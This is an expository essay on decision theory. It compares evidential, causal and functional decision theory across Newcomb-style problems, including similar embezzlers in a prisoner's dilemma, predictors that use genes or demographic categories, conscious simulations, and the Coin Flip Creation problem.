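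The model predicts when a student will classify a character against her own judgement. Suppose she has guessed "male" and then sees a character that, deep down, she is sure is female. Let c be the value to her of a correct classification and a the value of a correct guess. Calling the character male costs her c. If she knows that she would call it male whatever it looked like, her answer tells her nothing, and her chance of having guessed correctly stays at 50%. Calling it female would reduce that chance to zero. She therefore avoids bad news worth λ × a × 0.5 by calling it male, and she will do so if

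λ × a × 0.5 > c, or λ > 2c/a.

If a and c are equal, she has to give good news more than twice the weight of actual rewards. If a is four times c, a weight of one half is enough. Students should therefore bend their classifications more often when the bonus depends on guessing.

When a guess contradicted a student's original classification of a character, students changed the classification to fit the guess 40% of the time in the group with the classification bonus and 49% in the group with the guessing bonus. When the guess agreed with the original classification, they changed it anyway 22% and 16% of the time, respectively, which gives an idea of how often they were inconsistent. Pressing the key for "male" might have made the next character look more male, but that should have affected both groups about equally.

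The students also rated their confidence in each classification. Moderate self-deceivers gained the most confidence, and those who deceived themselves most often gained less. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec presume that the moderate self-deceivers didn't know they were deceiving themselves.

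## Two people formed by the same upbringing

In Quattrone and Tversky's imaginary election, a supporter could take her own decision to vote as a sign of what millions of like-minded people would do. The same inference can be made about just one other person. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have hacked their way onto their employer's list of people trusted to make payments. Neither can pay herself, so each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the morning of the payments, a change of policy allows each of them to pay herself up to $1,000. Each must decide, without talking to the other, whether to leave her payment alone ("cooperate") or to cancel it and send herself $1,000 ("defect"). They will never meet again, and each cares only about her own money. Alice's payoffs are:

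| | Sue cooperates | Sue defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Nozick's two brothers faced. Defecting earns Alice $1,000 more whatever Sue does, but if both defect they end up with $1,000 each instead of $1 million. Neal notes that the dilemma remains even if Alice would like Sue to have the million, as long as she would rather have an extra $1,000 herself.

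Suppose Alice and Sue grew up in the same town and went to the same school, and that this makes them somewhat likely to make similar choices. Their upbringing is then a common cause of their choices, and neither choice affects the other.

### Lewis's argument

Alice's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with Sue in place of the predictor. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are really one. In both, the agent can take $1,000 or leave it. In both, she may also get a million, and nothing she does now will influence whether she gets it. The only apparent difference is that in one case the million depends on a prediction and in the other it depends on a partner's choice. Lewis removed this difference in stages:

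1. The prediction need not come before the choice. Making it in advance is just one way to ensure that the agent can't influence it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result *could* be used to predict what she does.
3. One such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same situation and see whether it takes the $1,000.
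4. The replica can be a poor one, since EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the agent thinks it slightly better than chance (0.5005 with these prizes).
5. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as a fellow prisoner.

A prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side. Lewis added that such dilemmas are common in real life, so people can't dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to learn from. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that a player in a prisoner's dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other player's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent's act is evidence of the prediction. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology, because it doesn't help Alice decide what to do.

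Lewis thought that each prisoner should take the $1,000, however alike the two are and however certain they are of choosing alike. He also pointed out that partners may be alike because they share the same kind of irrationality rather than because both are rational. Two people from the same school could easily be alike in that way.

### Shared inclinations and shared deliberation

Suppose the school gave both girls a love of money. Alice can notice this in herself before she decides and infer that Sue probably loves money too. By the tickle defence, her decision then gives her no further evidence about Sue, so under EDT she should defect.

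Ahmed answers, in a passage that Neal quotes, that two people might instead share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation". Alice may know all her beliefs and desires at the start and which way she is leaning at every later stage. But to screen off her choice from Sue's, she would also have to know how her deliberation will end, and she can find that out only by deciding. Until then, she has to treat either decision as a sign of what Sue will do.

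The lopsided stakes make the argument more persuasive. Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if Sue is even a tenth of a percentage point more likely to cooperate given that Alice does. Suppose that, before Alice looks into herself, the probability that Sue cooperates is 60% given that Alice cooperates and 40% given that she defects, and that noticing her love of money removes 99% of the difference. The remaining fifth of a percentage point is still twice the threshold. The tickle defence would therefore lead Alice to defect only if her self-knowledge were almost complete.

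### How much one choice reveals

Neal works out how much Alice can learn from her own decision. Let q be the share of people with her background who would cooperate. She doesn't know q, so she spreads her probability over its possible values using a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is centred on one half and gets narrower as a increases. Her beliefs are then roughly what they would be if she had already watched 2a such people make this choice and half of them had cooperated. If she sees herself as typical, her own choice counts as one more observation. The probability that Sue cooperates is then:

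If Alice cooperates: (a + 1) / (2a + 1)

If Alice defects: a / (2a + 1)

The first figure is above one half by 1/(4a + 2), and the second is below it by the same amount. If a is 10, which is equivalent to her having seen 20 cases, the probabilities are 52.4% and 47.6%. Under EDT, cooperating is then worth about $523,800 and defecting about $477,200.

In general, EDT recommends cooperating if

1,000,000 / (2a + 1) > 1,000,

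which holds when a is below 499.5, or roughly 500. Alice should therefore cooperate under EDT unless she already has the equivalent of about 1,000 observed cases.

The cases do not have to be evenly split. If Alice had seen 10 people cooperate and 90 defect, Sue's probability of cooperating would be 11/101 if Alice cooperated and 10/101 if she defected. That difference is worth about $9,900 to Alice, so under EDT she should give up a certain $1,000 even though she will probably get nothing. Neal wonders whether people who say they follow EDT would give up the $1,000 in a Newcomb problem where the predictor was right about only 20% of one-boxers but 90% of two-boxers. He suspects that more of them would cooperate in the matching prisoner's dilemma. If so, people don't treat the two problems as the same, even if Lewis was right that rational agents should.

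The result depends on Alice's ignorance. Suppose she knew that exactly 70% of people with her background cooperate and that each decides independently. Sue's probability of cooperating would then be 70% whatever Alice did, just as a coin with a known bias has the same chance of landing heads whatever happened on the last toss. Their upbringing might still explain why so many people like them cooperate, but Alice's choice would not be evidence about Sue's. Neal therefore says that the common factors must be incompletely known. Ahmed's chancy mechanism needs the same condition, because if Alice knew the mechanism's chances, and chance operated separately in each woman, her decision would not be evidence about Sue's.

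### Why Neal would defect

Neal accepts that EDT recommends cooperating but thinks the recommendation is wrong. He imagines would-be embezzlers from a single population pairing up at random and facing Alice's choice. Whatever share of them cooperate, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners. On average, the defectors therefore end up $1,000 richer, so the objection that defectors end up poorer fails in this population.

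Cooperators can come out ahead if there are several populations. Suppose that there are two towns of equal size, that 80% of people cooperate in the first and 20% in the second, and that everyone has a partner from her own town. The average payoffs are:

| | First town | Second town | Both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | $800,000 | $200,000 | $680,000 |
| Defectors | $801,000 | $201,000 | $321,000 |

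Cooperators are richer overall because most of them come from the first town. Within each town, though, defectors have $1,000 more than cooperators. Alice can't choose which town formed her, so Neal still thinks she should defect. He suspects that people who feel uneasy about this are making a moral judgement about two women who care nothing for each other.

A follower of EDT can accept every number in the table. If Alice doesn't know which kind of town she comes from, she should expect $680,000 from one act and $321,000 from the other. Neal compares the acts within a single town, which holds fixed what she is uncertain about. His comparison shows that cooperating makes nobody richer, which evidential theorists do not dispute.

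Neal also thinks that ignorance of the causes makes the evidential reasoning more tempting than it should be. Many influences could have affected both women, and Alice can't list them all. He believes that if she knew exactly how they worked, she would see that she should defect. So, by the same sure-thing reasoning as in the lesion case, she should defect even without knowing.

### The conscientious liberal

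Neal's other example is about voting, and it assumes that voters are selfish. Voters who care about others may have an ordinary causal reason to vote, because the chance that one vote decides the result falls as the electorate grows, but the number of people who would benefit rises in proportion. For selfish voters, EDT may still recommend voting because voting is a good sign about turnout, while CDT recommends staying at home if voting takes any real trouble.

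He then describes an election in which EDT's recommendation is stranger. Tolerant people tend to be liberal, and conscientious people tend to be conservative. One voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and she supports the liberal candidate. She knows that conscientious people have a different way of deciding whether to vote than other people, who are more impulsive. Her decision is therefore evidence of how many conscientious people will vote, but not of how many others will.

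Suppose there are a million conscientious voters, 60% of them conservative, and one of the liberals is deciding whether to vote. If deciding to vote raises her estimate of their turnout by one percentage point, she should expect 6,000 more conservative votes and 4,000 more liberal ones. Under EDT she should stay at home, because deciding to vote would be evidence of a net conservative gain of 2,000 votes. CDT probably also recommends staying at home, because her vote is so unlikely to matter, but it might recommend voting if voting were easy enough. Neal finds the evidential reasoning bizarre. He thinks EDT's advice to vote or to cooperate seems attractive in other cases only because people already approve of voting and cooperating.

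Neal's example is less damaging once we ask what the conscientious people have in common. If they share a way of reasoning, a conscientious conservative who reasoned as this voter does would find that her own vote was good news, and she would go to the polls. So the voter's staying home for this reason is not a sign that conservatives are staying home too. The example works better if conscientious people share something that affects turnout whatever their politics, such as a sense of duty. But the voter might notice her sense of duty before she decides, and then much of the correlation would disappear.

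### Exact copies

Alice and Sue are only similar, but Yudkowsky and Soares give the same choice to an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who reason in the same way and know that they do. The clearest version uses two copies of one deterministic program, running in separate rooms with identical inputs. Unless a machine breaks down, the copies will do the same thing, so either both get $1 million or both get $1,000.

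CDT still recommends defecting. If one copy thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will cooperate, under CDT cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000. Critics of CDT object that she should expect neither amount, because she is certain to get $1 million if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects. CDT's figures depend on cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which the set-up makes impossible. Critics add that she can get the other copy to do anything she likes, such as raise an arm, by doing it herself.

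Lewis would reply that a prisoner who defects is better off than she would have been if she had cooperated, because her partner would have done the same thing either way. That is hard to accept here, because it requires us to imagine the copies behaving differently from each other, when the only thing we know about them is that they can't. A causal theorist can still insist that neither copy influences the other, but then she has to explain why an agent should base a choice on results the agent knows are impossible.

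The disagreement about copies comes partly from different ideas of what it means to intervene on an agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent who can see that her opponent has the same source code as she does. In one model, intervening on her policy changes only what her own machine does with that code. The code is then an ordinary common cause, and CDT recommends defecting. In the other model, the intervention changes what the code does everywhere, so her opponent's policy changes with hers, and FDT recommends cooperating. EDT recommends cooperating in both models, because her act is evidence about her opponent's.

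Their agent can find out what the code will do only by making her decision. So she may know everything about the common cause except its result, and her choice is still evidence. This helps clarify Neal's condition that the common factors be incompletely known. Even if Alice had a complete record of her schooling, her choice would still be evidence about Sue's unless she could work out from the record how people with that schooling choose.

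Copies also make the same choice in circumstances where similar people would not. One copy could make up a sentence and cooperate if it had an odd number of letters, and the other would make up the same sentence and reach the same decision. If Alice tried this, she would have little reason to expect Sue to match her. The correlation between their choices depends on Alice deciding roughly as people with her background usually do. She may be right to doubt that she is doing so if she is basing her decision on a Beta distribution. Like the farmer with the sprinklers, she might know something about how her act came about that makes the general statistics a poor guide to her own case.

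### How much similarity FDT needs

FDT handles exact copies easily because an agent and her twin run the same procedure, so a different output would change what both do. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, describes this as control. An agent who controls her own algorithm also controls her twin's, because they are the same algorithm.

The case where the procedures merely resemble each other is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the dependence between them is weaker but does not disappear. They return to their example of two calculators, either of which might go wrong. But a calculator that occasionally fails is still meant to compute the same sum as the other one, whereas Sue may reason in a similar style to Alice without working out the same thing.

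Sylvester Kollin, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that this breaks cooperation between realistic followers of FDT:

1. Real agents can't calculate everything that the ideal theory requires, so they use estimates and shortcuts.
2. Two agents will almost certainly use different shortcuts, so they run different functions, even if both are trying to follow FDT.
3. When one of them imagines her own function having a different output, the other's function stays as it was.
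4. Defecting then earns her $1,000 more whatever the other does, so FDT recommends it.

The two agents' choices are still correlated, because both functions approximate the same ideal. FDT ignores this correlation, as it ignores the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Kollin therefore prefers a version of FDT that uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does. Two sufficiently similar agents can then cooperate, although they may fail to if they are bad at judging how similar they are. Kollin also criticises *Cheating Death in Damascus* for saying that the twin runs only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm without explaining why an approximation is enough.

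One could reply that the agents might happen to use the same function. Let s be Alice's probability that she and Sue do. With Neal's payoffs, cooperating under FDT gains Alice an expected s × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she should cooperate if s is above 0.001. Kollin considers this kind of reply but thinks the probability will be too low, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference produces a different function.

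That depends on what counts as the same function. Kollin treats a decision theory as a table with a recommendation for every possible situation, so two agents who differ over one remote case are running different functions. By this standard, two calculators that disagreed only about some enormous sum would not be computing the same function when they both added 6288 and 1048. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the calculators would still seem to apply when they add 6288 and 1048. Kollin also considers agents who share only the part of the table that covers simple problems, and objects that they would have to divide up the table in exactly the same way. This requirement seems too strict, because Alice only needs the same calculation to settle what both women do in this dilemma, whether or not they would agree about anything else.

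A commenter on Kollin's essay made the related point that an agent adds shared functions to her model of the world because they help her predict what will follow from her decisions, and that different agents may reasonably draw the model differently. Alice could then treat Sue as running the same function for practical purposes. But FDT's advice would depend on how Alice drew the model, and if she drew it by asking how well her choice predicts Sue's, she would be close to following EDT.

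### What the school has to have taught

Alice's school could have influenced both women in several ways, and the theories need different assumptions about how it did. For EDT to recommend cooperating, the school must have affected something Alice can't fully detect before she decides, most plausibly how she deliberates. She must also be unsure which choice that schooling tends to produce, and think she is a typical product of it.

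Under CDT, Alice should defect whether the school shaped her tastes, her beliefs or her reasoning, provided that her choice has no effect on Sue's. But a causal theorist has to hold that Alice may treat Sue's choice as fixed while she compares her options, even if the school has made the two women as alike as copies of a program.

FDT recommends cooperating only if the school taught both women to settle this kind of question by the same calculation, which is more than EDT requires. A shared love of money is not enough, because it is an input to each woman's procedure, like the desire that the lesion produces. If Alice varies the output of her procedure, Sue's love of money and Sue's choice stay the same. The school could have taught them the same calculation through a simple rule, such as always asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But ordinary schooling leaves people to decide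 when a rule applies, and two former classmates could easily disagree about whether this one applies to embezzlers.

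## A predictor that reads genes or birthplace

A follower of FDT takes one box because the predictor has modelled her reasoning, but a predictor can predict well without modelling anyone. Caspar Oesterheld described such a predictor in an online discussion. In his example, a study has found that most people who take both boxes carry a certain gene, and that people who take one box do not. The predictor looks only at the agent's DNA. If it finds this "two-boxing gene", it leaves the opaque box empty, and otherwise it puts in the $1 million.

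Oesterheld presumed that most of his readers would take one box. He challenged them to say how the problem differs from the chewing-gum case, where the usual advice is to chew. Taking the extra $1,000 is like chewing the gum, the two-boxing gene is like CGTA, and an empty box is like an abscess. The predictor does little except fill the box or leave it empty according to the gene, so he redrew his causal diagram without it. The new diagram shows one gene with two effects, as in the chewing-gum case.

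His own guess was that readers add something to the medical stories without noticing, such as a craving from which the agent has already learned about her gene. Nothing similar happens with the boxes, because everybody wants the money and so the agent learns nothing from wanting it.

### Whether the choice reaches the gene

Several readers saw no conflict and recommended chewing the gum and taking both boxes. One argued that in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to a fact about what the agent will choose, and this fact depends on her decision, while whether she carries a gene does not. Others thought the two versions of Newcomb's problem were the same. They regarded DNA as a kind of source code, and a predictor can read a program's source code to find out whether it will one-box.

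That comparison works only if the gene settles the choice as completely as the code does. A program's code contains the whole calculation, so a predictor can work through it to get the result. A predictor that finds the two-boxing gene relies instead on what other carriers did, and they may have had reasons that the agent doesn't share. One reader concluded that the study can replace a simulation only if the people in it had similar information and decided in a similar way. If they chose on impulse, or had never heard of such a study, a careful reasoner could take both boxes.

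Oesterheld answered that the researchers could put their subjects in the agent's position by telling them about an earlier study. He had also considered counting the study as a simulation. But then the medical studies would be simulations too, to some degree, and he wondered whether the resulting theory would still differ from EDT.

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, looked instead at how the predictor picks its gene. The genes that make people reason as the agent does will correlate with two-boxing if those people take both boxes, but not if they take one. So which genes count as two-boxing genes depends partly on what people who reason like her choose.

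Suppose that among 1,000 people, 200 carry a gene that makes them take both boxes on impulse, 300 carry a gene for reasoning as Dai does, and 500 take one box out of habit. The predictor checks for the most common gene linked to two-boxing. The 300 reasoners should take one box. If they take both, the predictor checks for their gene, so they find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000 each. If they take one, the predictor checks for the impulsive gene instead, and they leave with $1 million each.

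Suppose the predictor picks a human gene at random and happens to pick one that correlates with two-boxing. The reasoners' choice doesn't affect which gene it checks. The same boxes are full either way, so they should take both.

Dai thought the gum case resembled the random version, because nobody looked for a gene correlated with chewing gum and then gave its carriers abscesses. Oesterheld had meant the other version and still didn't see the difference, since the body responds to the CGTA gene as regularly as his predictor responds to DNA. Dai's distinction answers the challenge for an agent who chooses on behalf of everyone who reasons as she does, but it gives a follower of CDT no reason to take one box, because the predictor has already read the DNA.

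### From nationality to simulation

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses predictors of this kind against FDT. In one example, Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality. In another, the predictor has painted the transparent box green because it knows that green is the agent's favourite colour. Neither predictor runs the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so under FDT the correlation is merely statistical and she should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. He objects that the intuition in favour of one-boxing, which was supposed to motivate FDT, never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

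MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. Suppose some physical process inclines people to one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person sees that the process will make someone a one-boxer and puts the money in herself. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking only the opaque box. But the person might understand only half of what she is doing, or none of it. The process could also become more complicated by small steps until it amounted to a predictor reasoning about the agent. FDT's recommendation has to switch somewhere in each series, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

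In the discussion below MacAskill's essay, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, denied that adding a person changes anything. FDT recommends one-boxing only if the process depends on the output of the agent's procedure, and someone looking at the process doesn't make it depend on that output. This reply seems right, and it would also apply to Oesterheld's gene. It doesn't help with the other series, where the process itself gradually becomes a model of the agent's reasoning.

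Several people replied that sudden switches are normal. If one hotel slowly raises its price, a traveller will at some point switch to another. But at that point she hardly cares which hotel she stays in. MacAskill's switch is more worrying if dependence is all or nothing, because one-boxing would go from $1,000 worse to nearly $1 million better in a single step.

The reply works better if the agent can be unsure whether the prediction depends on her procedure, as Alice could be unsure whether Sue was running the same function. The probability she assigns to this dependence can then rise smoothly as the predictor becomes more like a simulation. If a prediction that depends on her procedure is always right, FDT's recommendation switches when that probability crosses 0.001, where the two acts are worth the same, as in Alice's case.

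This requires a fact for her to be unsure about, and MacAskill denies that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite abroad. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which is true. One commenter answered that the two calculators plainly match step for step, and that it makes no difference if a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" instead of "two boxes". Demski granted that this is a big problem for FDT, but thought anyone who explains minds as computations already needs there to be facts about which algorithm a system runs.

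Demski was also less sure that the agent's reasoning makes no difference to a prediction based on nationality. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it led them and the agent to take both boxes. If she imagines her own reasoning leading to one box, perhaps she should imagine theirs doing so too. That would change the prediction if 55% of Scots are two-boxers, because the majority would become one-boxers, but not if 80% are. Demski thought it unclear that anyone should want to take one box when the predictor's method is this crude.

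Another commenter pointed out that if the predictor fills the box for Scots and never for the English, an Englishman who knows this also knows that his box is empty, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The theories disagree only if the agent lacks some information about the method.

### Sorting people into categories

Neal finds the same flaw in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing. An oracle on a game show asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. If she had just joined the department and didn't know what the others thought, her own choice would be evidence of theirs, and so of the prediction. But if she had previously worked in military intelligence, she might doubt that she was a typical student.

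Neal's own predictor avoids these difficulties and needs no new technology. It sorts people by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Those four facts give 16 categories. The predictor can use these facts without any explanation of why they correlate with one-boxing. Height, for example, might help only because it correlates with sex.

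One of Neal's examples has three categories. In a population of 1,000 the figures would be:

| Category | Would take one box | Would take both | Chance that the predictor fills the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 40 | 100% |
| Second | 30 | 270 | 0% |
| Third | 350 | 150 | 63.3% |

If the predictor always predicted the majority choice in each category, it would correctly predict 94% of one-boxers but only 59% of two-boxers. Because it uses a lottery in the third category, it correctly predicts just over 70% of each. At an accuracy of 70%, one-boxing is worth $700,000 under EDT and two-boxing $301,000.

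To find out how each category chooses, the predictor would have to run trials on people who believed it was already accurate, perhaps because it had bribed witnesses to say so. If it then couldn't achieve the accuracy it had claimed, it would claim a lower one and try again. The scheme is expensive and unethical, but Neal doesn't consider it impossible.

An experiment Shafir and Tversky published in 1992 suggests that an accuracy of about 70% is realistic. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. No such program existed, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal cautions that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested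 the rule on the same 40 people.

The predictor's record must also still apply to the agent given everything she privately knows. If she knows that she is in the first category and how the predictor treats that category, she knows that the box is full, and her choice gives her no further evidence. Neal proves that if the categories depend on something she can't observe, such as gene variants, she should trust the 70% figure exactly, even if she knows every other detail of the method.

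She may also know her category, as long as she has little idea how its members choose. In Neal's two-category examples, her confidence in the prediction stays at 70% if the categories are equally large. It drops to 63% if hers contains a fifth of the population, because the predictor could be 70% accurate overall while doing worse with a small group.

Facts that the predictor ignores can lower the agent's confidence more. She may have read Nozick's paper, or developed a headache while thinking about the boxes. If a fifth of people share such a trait, and she has no idea how it affects their choices, her confidence drops to 56%. EDT still recommends taking one box, since the threshold is only 50.05%. Neal admits that real people know far too much about themselves for anyone to guarantee this result, but he only needs a case we can imagine without magic.

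Neal thinks the agent should take both boxes. In his example, Norwegians and Italians have settled a town. They read different books, eat different food and go to different churches, and a predictor with access to some of this is right 80% of the time. As the agent takes both boxes, she expects the opaque one to be empty but can't say why. Perhaps reading *The Divine Comedy* affects which boxes people take. Neal argues, as he did about Alice and Sue, that she would take both if she could trace all the connections, so she should also take both when she can't. Followers of EDT can reply, as Ahmed did about the genetic test, that deciding with that knowledge is a different problem from deciding without it.

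### The same prediction for everyone

To make the causal reasoning easier to follow, Neal also describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one guess for a whole population. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and no one's if most would take both. Participants in Toronto might know that either 80% or 20% of the city's residents are one-boxers, but not which. Someone who finds the two equally likely and thinks she is typical should be 80% sure that most people would choose as she does. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000.

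If 80% of people are one-boxers, the one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and the two-boxers get $1,001,000. If only 20% are one-boxers, the one-boxers get nothing and the two-boxers get $1,000. The two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than the one-boxers, although each two-boxer expected to be poor. Neal concludes that one should take both boxes, and that no one-boxer in Toronto is in a position to ask a two-boxer, "Why ain'cha rich?"

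A follower of EDT could still ask the question by comparing the two kinds of city, since one-boxers are richer overall. But Neal would answer as he did about the embezzlers from two towns.

### Better opportunities and better decisions

When the predictor guesses each person's choice individually, one-boxers do leave richer than two-boxers from the same population. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells treats the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt as an inference to the best explanation, where the inference is that one-boxers are richer because they choose better. He thinks another explanation is better.

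In a case called Bluecomb, an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1 million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer because he has had better opportunities, but he has made the worse decision each time, since taking both boxes would have earned him another $1,000. EDT also recommends taking both, because each of them knows his own eye colour.

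Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On his account, the one-boxers are rich for the same reason Blue is.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem is unfair in this way. They agree that a problem could be rigged, for instance if a predictor rewarded only people who always pick the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor responds to the act it expects, not to how the agent arrives at it, so any agent who predictably takes one box gets the million.

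This answer is plausible if the predictor follows her reasoning to its end, because a different conclusion would have led to a different prediction. It fails if the predictor reads an inherited gene or the colour of her eyes, because Green could then take one box every month, as predictably as anyone, and still find it empty. The brain scan could be either kind of predictor, since the neural property it detects might be the reasoning itself or an inborn trait that only tends to go with it. Wells would say that this doesn't matter, because in both cases the agent can no longer change what the scan found.

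The taunt is also awkward for followers of EDT when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz points out that nearly everyone who takes one box in that version gets $1 million, while most people who take both get $1,000, although taking both is guaranteed to pay $1,000 more. EDT recommends taking both, so its followers can't dismiss the one-boxers' wealth here and rely on it when one box is opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by taking one box in both versions.

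Wells doesn't think that wealth is always irrelevant. If everyone has the same opportunities and some people still do better on average, they are probably choosing better. He has designed a problem in which this counts against EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor, which she believes is perfectly reliable, has guessed which she will do and set a light:

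- It turned the light on if the box holds the cheque and it expected her to take the box for free.
- It turned the light off if the box holds the invoice and it expected her to pay.
- In the other two cases it tossed a coin.

She may look at the light before she chooses. If she would rather not look, she has to pay a fee of $2,000. Under EDT, the two acts have these values once she has looked:

| | Light on | Light off |
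|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, for example, the box must contain the cheque. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two thirds. So EDT recommends paying whether the light is on or off. Before she looks, paying for the box is worth −$2,000 on average and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She can foresee that looking will lead her to pay for the box, so she gives up $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

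The coin gives them the same odds, so a follower of EDT can't blame her losses on worse opportunities, though she could blame them on deciding one step at a time. If she could commit in advance to a whole policy, as in Demski's updateless version of EDT, she would look at the light, ignore it and take the box for free.

### When the prediction needs a conscious simulation

Neal doubts that sorting people could make a predictor right 99.99% of the time. Someone's choice might depend on whether she recalls a particular memory, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation would be conscious, and neither it nor the real participant could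 tell which they were.

A participant who knows this has to allow for the possibility that she is the simulation. If she is, deciding to take one box puts $1 million in the real participant's box. If she is the real participant, it costs her $1,000. With an equal chance of being either, the advantage of taking one box under CDT is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as EDT does. This assumes that the simulation would care how much the real participant gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, but a participant who didn't care would have reason to take both boxes under CDT. Someone who thinks simulations have no experiences would also have reason to take both, since she would know she isn't one. Neal thinks she should treat the predictor like one that sorts people into categories.

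The chance of being the simulation only has to exceed 1 in 1,001 for taking one box to be better under CDT. CDT therefore has its own version of MacAskill's series, running from a card index to a conscious mind. Its recommendation also switches somewhere in the series, but if the participant's probability of being simulated rises gradually, the two acts are worth about the same at the switch.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations of the participant and goes with the majority. If all four versions of the participant choose at random with the same probabilities, they do best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. The real participant then expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if they all took one box. Because this gain comes from the versions sometimes choosing differently, Neal rejects the idea that they are one person who necessarily makes a single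 choice.

He uses the simulation case to explain why one-boxing seems so attractive when the predictor is nearly always right. If only a conscious simulation could be that accurate, CDT also recommends one-boxing, so the intuition doesn't favour EDT over CDT. But many people who have this intuition have presumably never wondered whether they might be simulations, so he has given them a reason to one-box without showing that it explains their intuition.

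Nobody knows whether detailed simulation of a human being is possible even in principle. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and Neal expects that even a very good copy of some people would sometimes choose differently from the original. But a predictor could copy a computer program exactly, along with its artificial surroundings, and run the copy on a faster machine. Neal leaves open whether a program in that position should decide as a person should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

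## An agent made to choose one way

Oesterheld's example of the two-boxing gene leaves it unclear how the gene came to be linked with taking both boxes. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, from *Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein, 2017), the agent's maker creates the link. An agent facing Newcomb's two boxes learns that Omega, an imaginary being that predicts flawlessly and never lies, created her. When Omega created her, it tossed a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega built her to take one box in this problem, and it put $1 million in the opaque box. If the coin landed tails, Omega built her to take both, and it left the opaque box empty. She doesn't know how the coin landed.

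He doesn't specify Omega's method. Omega may have given her EDT or CDT as her decision rule, or it may have added a single fixed instruction to an ordinary, messy human brain. The coin would influence her act through her decision rule in the first case, but would bypass her deliberation in the second.

### What the theories recommend

Under EDT she should take one box. If she does, she can be certain that the coin landed heads and that she will get $1 million, whereas taking both boxes would show that it landed tails and get her $1,000. EDT would still recommend one-boxing if Omega's work succeeded only 60% of the time because, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the link between her choice and the money doesn't have to be perfect.

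Under CDT, the coin has a 50% chance of having landed heads whatever she does now. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so she should take both boxes.

FDT also seems to recommend taking both, because a coin doesn't run any procedure. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the general rule that FDT behaves just like CDT if the agent's act is the only thing that depends on her decision function.

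Treutlein thinks that EDT is right here and that CDT, FDT and FDT's relatives are all wrong. Anyone who follows one of the other theories takes both boxes, and the problem stipulates that the opaque box is then empty. A commenter who defends FDT accepts that such an agent gets only $1,000 but denies that she has made a mistake. The commenter argues that her choice didn't make the coin land tails, and that adopting EDT wouldn't have helped her, since Omega would then have found some other way to make her a two-boxer.

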